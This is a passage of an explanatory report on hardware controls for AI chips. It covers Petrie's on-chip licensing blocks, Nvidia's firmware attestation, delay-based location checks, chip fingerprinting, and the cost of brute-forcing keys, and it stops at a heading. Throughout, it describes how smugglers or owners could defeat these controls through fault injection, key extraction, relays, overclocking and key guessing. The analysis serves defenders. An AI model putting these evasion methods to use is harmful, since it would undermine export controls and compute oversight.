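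### How many blocks an attacker must defeat

Petrie writes in his introduction that an attacker would have to defeat every block, but in his description of the design he writes that the attacker would have to defeat the majority. The number depends on where the blocks are. If they all control paths that every calculation uses, a single working block can stop the chip. If each processing core has its own blocks, an attacker might unlock half the cores and send all the work to them, and so still be able to use half the chip.

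The number of blocks matters most when each attempt to unlock one could ruin the chip. Suppose an attacker alters the blocks one by one, and each attempt has a 99.9% chance of unlocking the block without damaging the chip. The chance of getting through 1,000 blocks is about 37%, and the chance of getting through 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000. Laboratories can already edit the circuits of finished chips, but making thousands of edits on every chip would be much harder than making one.

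Some attacks leave no lasting damage, so the attacker can keep trying. A brief voltage disturbance or a laser pulse might make a block accept a false license. If it took a minute to fool each block, fooling 10,000 blocks would take nearly a week, and the attacker would gain one ordinary allowance, perhaps half a day of computing. But a voltage disturbance can affect the whole chip at once, so an attacker might fool many blocks together if they all checked their licenses at the same moment. Petrie proposes having the blocks check at random times and adding detectors that reset the allowance when they sense a disturbance.

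His main aim is to stop a secret, non-state project with a budget of around $1 billion from using 10,000 or more chips without authorization. He considers defending against a government that openly attacks the chips a more ambitious goal. Vladimir_Nesov likewise thought that painstaking work on individual chips would be of little use, because training an advanced model takes many chips running for weeks. He expected that nobody could bypass well-distributed checks on more than 10,000 chips, but said he was reasoning from general principle, not from specific knowledge of how such attacks work.

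### What the blocks have in common

All these estimates assume that defeating one block doesn't help defeat the next. But ten thousand copies of a flawed circuit all have the same flaw. If a malformed license could make one block add to its allowance, the owner could send that license to every block without opening the chip.

Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs. The simplest change is to lay out the same circuit in different ways, which makes physical attacks harder to repeat but doesn't remove logical errors. Other blocks could use different signature methods, including some that resist quantum computers. Some could make each nonce from a permanent block ID and a counter stored in antifuses, instead of using random numbers. Those blocks need a high-voltage supply to advance the counter, and several would probably share one. An attacker who disabled that supply might stop the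 counters and reuse licenses.

A block could also use a symmetric key shared with the authorizer. This protects against a breakthrough in public-key mathematics, but the block then contains a secret that an attacker may try to read. Petrie would give each block a different 256-bit key. For a million chips with 10,000 such blocks each, the authorizer would have to store 320 gigabytes of keys and keep them secret. Petrie also outlines a block that uses no cryptography, only a long secret shared with the authorizer.

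Mixing lock designs helps only if the chip needs every kind to work. Suppose half the cores have only elliptic-curve blocks and the other half have only symmetric ones. An attacker who broke the elliptic-curve method could unlock half the chip. If every core needed both kinds, the attacker would gain nothing until they also broke the symmetric ones.

An attacker can also avoid the blocks. If the blocks guard the circuits for addition but not a separate route that performs the same calculation, the attacker can rewrite the software to use that route. Adding more blocks to the guarded circuits would not prevent this. Petrie proposes inspecting the layout to make sure that every path for data or computation passes through several blocks. Someone at the design company or the factory could also insert a hidden bypass, so he proposes having inspectors take apart and photograph a sample of the finished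 chips.

The authorizer's private key is another shared weakness, and it is harder to protect because the design needs so many signatures. With 10,000 blocks per chip and two licenses a day, a million chips would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. Machines signing around the clock would need access to the key, so the authorizer couldn't keep it in a vault and take it out only occasionally, and attackers would have more opportunities to reach it. Petrie suggests joint signatures, separate keys for each batch of chips, and hardened signing devices. But a public key in the chip's wiring is permanent, so if the matching private key leaked, the authorizer could not switch chips already sold to a new key.

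Nvidia objects that kill switches "create single points of failure". Spreading the check across the chip addresses this objection for the hardware but not for the authorizer, whose failure could still stop every chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares Petrie's blocks with the single guarantee processor of the flexHEG proposals, which sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. The blocks provide redundancy but are exposed across the chip. The enclosed processor is easier to protect physically, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has worked out how much it would slow the AI chip by handling all of that chip's traffic. The survey favors the enclosed processor for international verification. A chipmaker could use both, and Petrie lists secure enclosures as an extra defense for his blocks.

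### What the design would cost

The blocks would take up little space but would complicate the layout of an already crowded chip. Petrie notes that chip designers routinely include circuits from outside suppliers and could place the blocks where the added delay wouldn't slow the chip. Leading chip designers would still have to do substantial work on a feature that Nvidia publicly opposes.

A faulty block could stop a lawful owner's chip. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one failure, or about 1,000 chips in a data center of 100,000. A designer could let the chip work around a few dead blocks, but an attacker would then have that many fewer blocks to defeat. Petrie expects ordinary design and testing methods to keep such faults under control, as they do for other parts of a chip.

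False alarms are another risk. Cale's *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* describes hypothetical chips that destroy themselves when they overheat. An attacker could repeatedly sabotage the air conditioning until the company gave up on the protection. Petrie's disturbance detectors would do less harm because they only reset the allowance. Still, an unstable power supply could leave an honest owner waiting for new licenses.

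Petrie estimates that the requests also carry roughly 10 kilobytes per chip out of the building, and warns that this may worry operators of isolated data centers. A 128-bit nonce takes 16 bytes, so 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes and 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. Random nonces look like encrypted data, so a guard inspecting the outgoing file couldn't tell whether someone had hidden stolen information in it. A single nonce for the whole chip would reduce the request to 16 bytes, but every block would then depend on the same random number generator.

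The embedded off-switch is a design with no publicly known prototype. Petrie bases his figures on published circuits and on calculation, not on tests of a chip containing the blocks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts such off-switches in its "requires R&D" category, for technology that is plausible but has no working prototype.

If development takes as long as CNAS estimates and deployment takes another four years, on-chip mechanisms would take five and a half to eight years to come into wide use. Once chips with these mechanisms were on sale, their share of total computing power could grow faster than this suggests. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the blocks, chips without them would provide about 8% of the total after three years, though they would still run without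 a license.

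## How a chip proves its identity, firmware and location

Operating licenses for AI chips are still a proposal, but Nvidia's data-center chips can already attest to their identity and firmware. Cloud customers can use this to confirm that they are renting genuine, unmodified hardware before they load confidential data onto it. An export official would want the same confirmation and would also need to know which country the chip is in. A signature alone can't show where the chip is, so location checks also measure how long the chip takes to reply.

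A chip's proof of identity has to come from inside the chip because anyone can move a label. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that alleged smugglers moved serial-number stickers onto dummy servers. An inspector who read only the stickers could have recorded every server as present after the real ones had gone.

### The chip's key and its certificates

During manufacture, Nvidia gives each chip its own private key, which should never leave the chip. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed file that identifies the matching public key as belonging to a genuine Nvidia device. The verifier needs the certificate because anyone can generate a pair of keys, so a correct signature from an unknown key doesn't prove that it came from a genuine Nvidia device.

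Certificates form a chain that starts with a public key the verifier already trusts, called the root. The root's private key signs a certificate for a second key, the second may sign one for a third, and the last signs the chip's certificate. A company can lock the root's private key away and use the lower keys for daily work. If a lower key leaks, the company can cancel it without replacing the root, although every chip certified with that key would need a new certificate.

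For its network devices, Nvidia (2025) lists elliptic-curve signatures on the standard P-384 curve, which uses 384-bit private keys, and the SHA-384 hash function. The devices exchange messages using version 1.1 of the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard. Nvidia's GPUs also use SPDM to report on their firmware.

### Measuring the firmware

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-384 produces 384 bits, or 48 bytes. If an owner changes a single character of the firmware, the hash changes completely, and no known method can construct a second file with the same hash. A verifier can therefore check large firmware by comparing 48 bytes. In attestation, such a hash is called a measurement.

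The device has to measure each piece of firmware before running it, because modified firmware could otherwise report a false hash for itself. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how the company's BlueField-3 network processor records the results in its certificates. One certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first piece of firmware that an update can change. The next certificate contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterward. The first code to run has no earlier code to measure it, so it has to be part of the root of trust.

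Nvidia's network cards report their settings and whether anyone has used a debug token since the last restart, as well as firmware hashes, according to Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Debug tokens unlock functions for customer support and testing, so a card with genuine firmware could still be less secure than usual while a token is active. Firmware hashes alone wouldn't reveal this.

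### One check from start to finish

Suppose a verifier wants to check an H100 in a data center in Singapore. A developer who asked *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* on Nvidia's forum outlined the process for Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H100 and H200. With the reasons filled in, it runs as follows:

1. The verifier generates a nonce and sends it to the server that contains the chip.
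2. The driver passes the nonce to a small management processor inside the GPU, which returns a signed report containing the nonce and the measurements.
3. The verifier obtains the chip's certificate, follows the chain up to Nvidia's root, and checks that Nvidia hasn't revoked any certificate along the way.
4. The verifier uses the public key in the chip's certificate to check the signature on the report, and confirms that the report contains the right nonce.
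5. The verifier compares the measurements of the driver and the basic start-up firmware with the values that Nvidia has published for genuine versions.

Nvidia publishes these values in files called Reference Integrity Manifests. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, shows some of the entries, including one for version 535.104.05 of the driver for the GH100, the processor inside the H100, and one for a particular version of the start-up firmware. Nvidia signs the manifests, so the verifier has to check a second chain of certificates to confirm that nobody has altered the reference values.

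A match shows that Nvidia released the firmware, but it may be an old version with a known flaw. The verifier therefore also needs a rule about which versions to accept. For example, if Nvidia fixed a security bug in March, an official might accept the older version until June and reject it after that.

To check for revocation, the verifier asks an online server whether each certificate is good, revoked or unknown. The request contains its own nonce, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* includes a field showing whether the reply contains the same one. Without that check, an owner whose chip's certificate Nvidia had revoked could intercept the request and send back an old reply saying the certificate was good.

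Revocation works only after Nvidia learns that something is wrong. If a researcher published a chip's private key, Nvidia could revoke the certificate that day. But a smuggler who had extracted a key would keep quiet about it, so the certificate would stay valid.

Nvidia offers a Remote Attestation Service that receives the evidence, compares it with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Customers can also run a verifier on their own machines, and Intel's attestation service can use one. Intel notes that such a verifier still depends on Nvidia for the manifests and the certificate status. Intel also explains that the protected environment on a GPU relies on a protected environment on the server's main processor to establish trust in the GPU. A weakness in the main processor could therefore undermine that trust even if the GPU were sound.

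This dependence on Nvidia is a modest problem for the US government, which can regulate the company. It would be a larger problem for a rival government, which would have to trust an American company to say which chips are genuine and which firmware is acceptable.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves only that a key certified by Nvidia signed certain values after the verifier chose the nonce. The verifier infers that a genuine chip was running the reported firmware at the time of signing. This inference holds if the key is still inside its chip and the root of trust measured the firmware correctly. The table applies this reasoning to several cases.

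| What has happened | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| The owner sends last month's report again | The nonce is wrong |
| The chip is running modified firmware | A measurement doesn't match the reference value |
| A counterfeiter has made a chip with its own key | The certificates don't lead to Nvidia's root |
| Someone has extracted the chip's key, and Nvidia knows | Nvidia has revoked the certificate |
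| Someone has extracted the chip's key, and Nvidia doesn't know | The report is valid |
| The owner has moved the chip to another country | The report is valid |
| The owner is renting the chip to a banned company | The report is valid |

The last case matters because a company can use an AI chip from anywhere with an internet connection. Neither the key nor the firmware changes when a new customer logs in, so a chip that a hospital uses to read scans sends the same report as one that a military laboratory uses to train a model. An official has to rely on the cloud company's records to find out who the customer is. Finding out what the chip is computing would require a different mechanism, such as a trusted program that measures the work and adds its own signed results.

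A report also describes only one moment. If a verifier checks a chip every morning, the owner could load other firmware at noon and restore the approved version overnight, provided secure boot accepted both. More frequent checks would leave less time for this, and unannounced checks would make it riskier.

### Turning a delay into a distance

Attestation does give location checks a starting point, because it produces a reply that only the chip's key could have signed. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and measures the time *t* until the signed reply arrives. The signal has traveled to the chip and back, and it can't have traveled faster than light. If *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* to the chip has an upper limit:

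*d* ≤ *ct*/2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond in a vacuum, so a round trip of 1 ms puts the chip within 150 km. Light travels at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fiber, so the same round trip puts the chip within about 100 km. Any time the chip spends signing also counts toward *t*, making the chip look farther away than it is.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a chip can seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Suppose an official wants to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or has gone to China. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 12 ms, the chip is at most 1,800 km away and can't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland.

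A smuggler can't hide a chip in Shenzhen by leaving a relay in Kuala Lumpur to forward the nonce and bring back the signed answer, because the signal still has to travel to Shenzhen and back. But if the smuggler has extracted the chip's key, the relay can sign the answer itself. The timing measurement therefore shows where the chip is only if the key hasn't been extracted.

The test is harder near borders. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is about 100 km from Gdansk, in Poland. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply in less than 0.7 ms, including the time the chip takes to sign it. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao, on the Chinese coast, so a landmark in Seoul could allow nearly 4 ms.

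### The IAPS design

These two pairs of cities come from a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares three ways to locate a chip. Satellite positioning is accurate to within 3 to 100 meters, but researchers have built equipment for about $200 that fakes the signals. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that satellite signals often can't get through data center walls. Methods that use internet addresses or nearby radio transmitters can be accurate to within 50 to 500 meters, but one researcher fooled such a method for less than $120.

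IAPS recommends the third method, delay, although its accuracy ranges from about 10 km to 1,000 km. Landmark servers around the world would exchange signed messages with the chips, and software would combine the distances estimated from the delays. If a chip is found to be within 1,000 km of a landmark in Tokyo and 800 km of one in Osaka, it must be where the two circles overlap. A central registry would record who bought each chip and where it should be, so that officials could look for mismatches.

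IAPS estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, which is small compared with the value of the chips. The estimate assumes that the chips' existing security features are good enough, so it doesn't include new hardware to protect the keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates the method as highly feasible but relatively imprecise, and estimates that it would take two to four years of work.

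The hardest design choice is which signal speed to assume. The speed of light in a vacuum is safe because no attacker can send a signal faster, but internet traffic is much slower. In one IAPS example, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. After experiments with real delays, IAPS concluded that chips that really are near a landmark might fail a test based on light speed in a vacuum more than half the time.

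A verifier could instead calibrate the test to normal internet delays, so that more correctly located chips would pass. But an owner could avoid the usual detours and congestion by leasing a private fiber-optic cable. If the verifier assumed that a 10 ms reply normally meant 600 km, a chip at the end of a direct cable could be up to 1,000 km away and still pass. Straight radio links would be even faster. The rule that delay can't be removed is therefore reliable only if the verifier assumes the fastest possible link.

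More landmarks would shorten the routes and reduce the need to calibrate. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) presents a delay-based service with global coverage that located computers to within 100 km across much of the area tested. When some participants exaggerated distances, one of the service's two protocols stayed more than 95% accurate, provided that most of the measuring servers were honest. This result is encouraging for country-level checks, but the accuracy depends on having servers spread across many directions and several internet providers.

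An owner can also exaggerate distances to mislead software that estimates a chip's exact location. Adding 5 ms of delay for one landmark and 20 ms for another can shift the estimate toward a place the owner chooses. An official can avoid this by checking only whether the chip has proved that it is close enough to an approved landmark, because added delay makes that test harder to pass.

A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply. IAPS proposes treating a missing reply as a reason to investigate, and officials would have to distinguish smuggled chips from broken ones and from those in isolated data centers. If the chip also needed licenses, the authorizer could refuse the next one until the owner explained the missing reply.

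### Identifying a chip without a stored key

An extracted key defeats the whole check, so Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its small physical differences from other chips (*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, ICML workshop, 2026). Chips of the same model differ because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform, and these differences affect how quickly parts of the chip respond.

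One test makes the chip's processing units race many times to increase a shared counter. Each unit records the number it reads on its turn, and these records show the order in which the units arrived. The order varies from chip to chip but stays similar when the same chip runs the test again, so it can serve as a fingerprint.

Each test uses a different seed, a number that sets which threads take part and how long each one waits. If the fingerprint were always the same, an owner could record it and replay it after moving the chip. Before the chip was sold, the verifier would run the test with many secret seeds and store the resulting fingerprints. Later it would send the chip one of those seeds, compare the answer with the stored fingerprint and never use that seed again.

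Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips from a cloud service and ran the test 10 times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They used eight runs from each set of 10 as the stored record and tried to match the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match of two runs (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

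These results may not hold for a large fleet. The test could confuse 276 pairs among 24 chips, but about 5 billion among 100,000. A verifier who already knew which chip should answer could compare the reply with that chip's record alone, but would have to decide how close a match to require. Tee and Happel found that the same chip occasionally gave quite different results, so a strict threshold would reject some genuine chips, and loosening it to accept them would also let in some decoys. Wrongly rejecting even 1% of genuine chips would produce 1,000 false alarms in each round of checks on 100,000 chips.

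Aging might also change a chip's fingerprint, since chips spend years at high temperatures and some travel between data centers. Tee and Happel say further work must establish whether fingerprints stay stable over a chip's life, after transport and restarts, and across a range of temperatures. If the fingerprints drift slowly, the verifier might be able to update its records after each successful check, but this would require fresh measurements for all the unused seeds, taken while the chip was in its owner's possession.

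Collecting enough fingerprints would also take time. Weekly checks for five years would need 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, the chipmaker would have to test each chip for about 1 hour and 40 minutes before selling it. The stored fingerprints would be as sensitive as a list of secret keys, since a thief could use them to impersonate any chip on the list.

The most serious doubt is whether the owner could imitate the chip's results. The owner can run the test on the chip as often as they like with their own seeds, collect millions of results and train a model to predict the rest. Tee and Happel accept that the scheme fails if such a model can answer quickly enough, and call for repeated attempts to break it. They also suggest developing many different tests, so that an attacker who could imitate the known ones would still risk being caught by a new one.

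The imitation wouldn't have to be perfect if the smuggler could speed up the real chip. A run takes 2.9 seconds, which the verifier has to subtract before converting the delay into a distance. Running the chip 1% faster would gain the owner 29 ms, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km through fiber and back, which is more than the distance of about 2,600 km between Singapore and Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognize the danger of overclocking (running a chip above its normal speed). Their method needs either a much shorter test or one whose running time an owner can't reduce by even a fraction of a percent.

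### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's system still relies on stored keys. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a monitoring service for data centers and stressed that installing it would be optional for customers. The software would collect information about the chips but could not change their settings. An Nvidia official said the service would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services do, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

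Converge Digest reported that the service, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. It is free, and Nvidia has published the code of the program that customers install, so they can check what data it collects. Nvidia says the service verifies each chip's firmware daily or on demand through the attestation process described above. Nvidia's introduction to the service also mentions grouping machines by physical or cloud location, but does not describe a delay-based check.

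It is unclear whether the chip's key signs the reply that Nvidia times. If it does, the owner can't fake a nearby location without the key. If the monitoring program on the host computer answers by itself, the owner could leave that computer in Malaysia and send the chip elsewhere. The daily attestation wouldn't necessarily reveal the move, because the owner could forward the request to the chip and return its valid report.

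Participation was initially voluntary. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region now had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. The service remained optional elsewhere, and Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

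The 30 November requirement for specialist cloud companies abroad goes further because it will let the Commerce Department audit the identity and location of their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rules or what penalties it will impose.

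Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is a large deployment for a new service. However, O'Gara and colleagues point out that a single leading AI developer typically uses more than 100,000 advanced chips. The requirement also applies to a particular group of cloud companies, while a smuggler may buy through a shell company unconnected to cloud services.

Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two newest generations. Many of the chips that smugglers have moved are older. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS that traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through Southeast Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025, all of them A100s, H100s or models based on the AD102 processor. The H200, for which the US government opened a path to China in January 2026, is, like the H100, a chip from the older Hopper generation.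 Fleet Intelligence can list an H200 in an operator's inventory and monitor its temperature, but it doesn't use the chip's key to confirm that it is genuine.

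## How long a key or token must be to resist guessing

Licensing and attestation both depend on keys that nobody can guess, and longer keys are harder to guess. The required length depends mainly on how fast an attacker can test guesses and how much the attacker can spend.

### Guessing with and without the chip

In offline guessing, the attacker already has something to check guesses against and needs only computers. For example, every chip in a public-key licensing scheme contains the authorizer's public key, so an attacker who has read that key from one chip can test candidate private keys anywhere. If a chip instead shares a symmetric key with its authorizer, an attacker who has recorded one nonce and the authorizer's encrypted reply can encrypt the nonce with candidate keys until the result matches the reply.

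In online guessing, an attacker can test a guess only by submitting it to the chip, so the chip's response time limits how fast they can guess. A secret 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, and trying them all at one guess a second would take 136 years. If the attacker could check guesses offline, a single modern GPU making 10 billion guesses a second would try them all in less than half a second.

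A single license can face both offline and online guessing. To keep licenses short, a designer might have the authorizer calculate a 32-bit code from the chip's nonce and a shared 128-bit key. An attacker could then guess the key offline or the code online. The short code is safe only if the chip limits how often anyone can try. Even with that limit, an owner with 10,000 chips could submit guesses to all of them at once and expect a first success in about five days, although that success would unlock only one chip for one license.

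### Why a 256-bit key can give 128 bits of security

The best known attack on a good symmetric cipher is to try the keys one by one, so a 128-bit key for AES, the most widely used cipher, gives about 128 bits of security. A public key gives an attacker information about the private key, because the two are mathematically related.

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number, and the public key is the point reached by taking that many equal steps from a known starting point. A computer can reach that point without taking each step individually, even when the number is large, but nobody knows an easy way to work out the number of steps from the final point.

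Suppose there are only 10,000 possible private keys and the right one is 7,342, which means the public key is the point 7,342 steps from the start. An attacker could try all 10,000 keys, but it is faster to list the points 0 to 99 steps from the start and then move backward from the public key in jumps of 100 steps. After 73 jumps the attacker lands on the listed point 42 steps from the start, so the key is 73 × 100 + 42. This method takes at most about 200 operations, or twice the square root of 10,000.

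The same shortcut reduces the work for a 256-bit key to roughly 2^128, the square root of 2^256. Better versions of the attack avoid storing the list, but none is known to be much faster on a well-chosen curve. An elliptic-curve key therefore has to be about twice as long as a symmetric key of equal strength. The P-384 keys in Nvidia's network devices give about 192 bits of security.

RSA keys have to be longer still because the known methods of factoring are much faster than trying every private key. Cryptographers frequently conjecture that 3,072-bit RSA, the 256-bit curve P-256 and AES-128 have the same security level, 2^128 (Bernstein and Lange, 2013, *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*).

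Bernstein and Lange also criticize the usual definition of that level because it counts the steps needed to run an attack but not the work of finding the attack. They show that attacks well below 2^128 steps exist for all three systems if someone has done a vast calculation in advance. With that calculation included, the whole attack would take much more work than an ordinary 2^128 search, so they stress that users need not worry. They recommend counting the work of constructing an attack, and measuring both the time it takes and the chip area it occupies. This gives chip designers a reason to convert the number of steps into a cost in money.

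### How many bits a budget can search

If an attacker has a budget of *B* dollars and can make *g* guesses per dollar, they can make *B* × *g* guesses in total. That is enough to try every key of a certain length:

bits searched = log2(*B* × *g*) = log2 *B* + log2 *g*

Doubling the budget therefore gains the attacker one bit, as does halving the price of a guess.

Suppose a GPU costs $2 an hour to rent and makes 10^10 guesses a second. It makes 3.6 × 10^13 guesses an hour, or 1.8 × 10^13 per dollar, which is about 2^44. Since $1 billion is about 2^30 dollars, it pays for about 2^74 guesses, which is the number of possible 74-bit keys.

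The table applies the same two assumptions to several levels of security. The costs are calculated from those assumptions, not taken from a published source. The last column assumes a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, which together make about 2^75 guesses a year and cost $1.75 billion a year to rent.

| Bits of security | Example | Cost of a full search | Time with 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | DES, the US standard cipher of 1977 | $4,100 | 72 seconds |
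| 64 | Older mobile phone encryption | $1 million | 5 hours |
| 80 | A 163-bit elliptic curve | $69 billion | 38 years |
| 96 | A cipher for radio tags | $4.5 × 10^15 | 2.5 million years |
| 112 | A 224-bit elliptic curve | $3 × 10^20 | 160 billion years |
| 128 | AES-128 or a 256-bit elliptic curve | $2 × 10^25 | 10^16 years |

An attacker who tries symmetric keys in random order finds the right one halfway through on average, so the expected cost is half the figure shown. The table's elliptic-curve figures treat one step of the attack as the same amount of computation as one guess at a symmetric key. A real step takes considerably more, so the attack would cost more than shown on the same GPU.

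### Checking the assumed rate

The assumed rate of 10^10 guesses a second is slightly low, which favors the defender. Specops' *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?*, published in March 2026 by a company that sells password-security software, compares benchmarks from the password-recovery program Hashcat. In these benchmarks, Nvidia's H200 calculates 15.1 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, AMD's MI300X 24.7 billion and Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, 27.7 billion. Tezcan and Leander's *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA* (2025) lists a rate of 2^34.64, or about 27 billion, AES-128 keys a second on an RTX 4090. At 2.7 times the assumed rate, an attacker could search for a key only 1.4 bits longer in the same time.

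The AI chips guess more slowly than a cheaper gaming card because guessing uses 32-bit whole-number arithmetic, while most of their circuits are designed for the low-precision arithmetic that AI needs. A warehouse full of AI chips is therefore not ideal for breaking their own licenses. Software also affects the results. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* notes that the MI300X has more whole-number capacity than the RTX 5090 but is still slower, because Hashcat's code is better optimized for Nvidia's chips.

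The price of $2 an hour is also reasonable. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 in November 2026 for a group of chips that includes the H100 and H200, and $5.45 for the newest group. An H200 at $1.60 would make about 2^45 guesses per dollar, one bit more than the example. Price changes that matter a great deal to an AI company barely affect a key's security. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices, which helped defenders only as much as adding half a bit to the key.

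The choice of hardware makes a larger difference. Curi Martínez and Ramele (2026), in *Renting the Cracking Machine*, tried to find DES keys on 37 rented servers without GPUs. Each server cost $0.34 an hour and tested 2.91 million keys a second, or about 2^35 guesses per dollar. They searched only a tiny part of the key space and extrapolated that a full search would cost $2.3 million. At the GPU rate in the table, it would cost about $4,100.

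The experiment also shows that an attacker can shorten the search by renting more servers without raising the total cost much. At the measured rate, 37 servers would need 21 years for a full search. The servers can work independently, so the attacker could rent about 140,000 of them for a day and expect to find the key for roughly $1.2 million, the same average cost as a slower search. A long search time on one computer is therefore no protection if the total price is low.

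Better programming can help an attacker as much as a larger budget. Tezcan and Leander attacked TEA3, a cipher with 80-bit keys that police and military radios use. Their first program tested 2^27.39 keys a second on an RTX 4090. A redesigned program tested 2^34.71 a second on the same card, about 160 times as many, which is enough to search keys 7 bits longer in the same time. Even so, they calculated that searching all 80-bit keys in a year would take 1.36 million of these cards. At $2 an hour each, the cards would cost about $24 billion. That is roughly a third of the figure in the table, because the card tests keys nearly three times as fast as the rate used in the example.

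An attacker with modest resources can already guess a 64-bit key. Tezcan and Leander needed the equivalent of 11 RTX 4090s running for a year to search the 64-bit keys in older mobile phone networks. Tezcan wrote in a blog comment that 2,400 cards could break any of these phone connections in 38 hours. At $2 an hour per card, the attack would cost about $180,000. The comment was a reply to *Improvements in Brute Force Attacks* (Schneier 2025), which said that none of the attacks was practical yet.

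### Custom machines

A well-funded attacker could also build chips designed only to guess keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built Deep Crack, a machine that searched for DES keys. *Hardware Implementation of Algorithm for Cryptanalysis* (2013) puts its cost at about $250,000 and its speed at 88 billion keys a second. At that speed a full search would take nine and a half days, not the 56 hours the paper gives, which is only enough time to try about a quarter of the keys. Even so, the machine showed that a small organization could break 56-bit encryption.

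*Quantifying Shannon's Work Function for Cryptanalytic Attacks* (2010) estimates that a custom chip with as many transistors as a 2010 graphics processor, all devoted to DES, would find a 56-bit key in 133 seconds on average. That implies about 2.7 × 10^14 guesses a second, roughly 16,000 times the DES rate that Tezcan and Leander list for an RTX 4090 and enough to search a key 14 bits longer in the same time. Because the chip is hypothetical and DES is unusually easy to build in hardware, 14 bits is better treated as a pessimistic allowance than as a prediction.

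With this allowance, a $1 billion attacker could search a keyspace of about 88 bits if each custom chip cost no more to run than a rented GPU. That is enough to break an 80-bit symmetric key. A 128-bit key would leave a margin of 40 bits, so the attacker would need about a trillion times as much money to break it.

### Attacking many keys at once

An attacker who needs any one of many keys, rather than a particular key, may find one much sooner. Suppose a million chips each share a different symmetric key with the authorizer, and each receives the same message encrypted with its own key. An attacker who has recorded all million encrypted messages can encrypt the message once with a candidate key and check whether the result matches any of them. Each guess is about a million times as likely to succeed, so the defender loses log2(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, of security.

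Bernstein (2015) argues in *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free* that standards bodies have neglected this effect. One attack he mentions is on a version of HMAC, a common method of making authentication codes with a shared key. The attacker obtains the code for the same message from 2^20 users and finds one user's 80-bit key after about 2^60 operations. At 2^44 operations per dollar, the price of finding a key falls from $69 billion to about $65,000.

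Cryptographers disagree about whether the effect threatens 128-bit keys. Bernstein (2022) described an attack that makes 2^98 guesses against 2^40 AES-128 keys and should break about a thousand of those keys. He called it large-scale but feasible, while Yehuda Lindell considered such attacks far out of range for everyone. At the GPU rate, 2^98 guesses would cost $18,000 trillion. The pessimistic allowance for custom chips lowers the cost to about $1 trillion, still far beyond the budgets that designers of chip licensing consider.

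A licensing scheme can prevent an attacker from saving work by attacking many chips at once, because that saving depends on every chip encrypting the same message. In the mailing-list discussion *Dan Bernstein has a new blog entry on key breaking*, Christian Huitema asked whether modern systems don't already prevent such attacks by adding a different starting value to each message. Petrie's symmetric security blocks get this protection from a random nonce. Each block's reply encrypts a different number, so the attacker has to repeat the work for every block. A scheme that sent every chip an encrypted copy of a fixed phrase such as "license approved" would lose this protection.

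The attacker may also gain little from a random success. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each have 10 billion symmetric keys, but finding one would unlock only one block on one chip. Petrie's 256-bit keys for these blocks leave an ample margin even if an attacker could somehow guess against all of them at once, which would cut the effective key length by 33 bits.

Having many elliptic-curve public keys to attack doesn't make it easier to find the first private key. An attacker can already turn one public key into as many related ones as they like, so having more real ones doesn't help. This is one reason Bernstein objects to NIST, the US standards agency, describing AES-128 and 256-bit elliptic curves as comparable in strength. It also means an authorizer can use separate signing keys for different batches of chips without making it easier to guess one of them.

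### Choosing the budget to defend against

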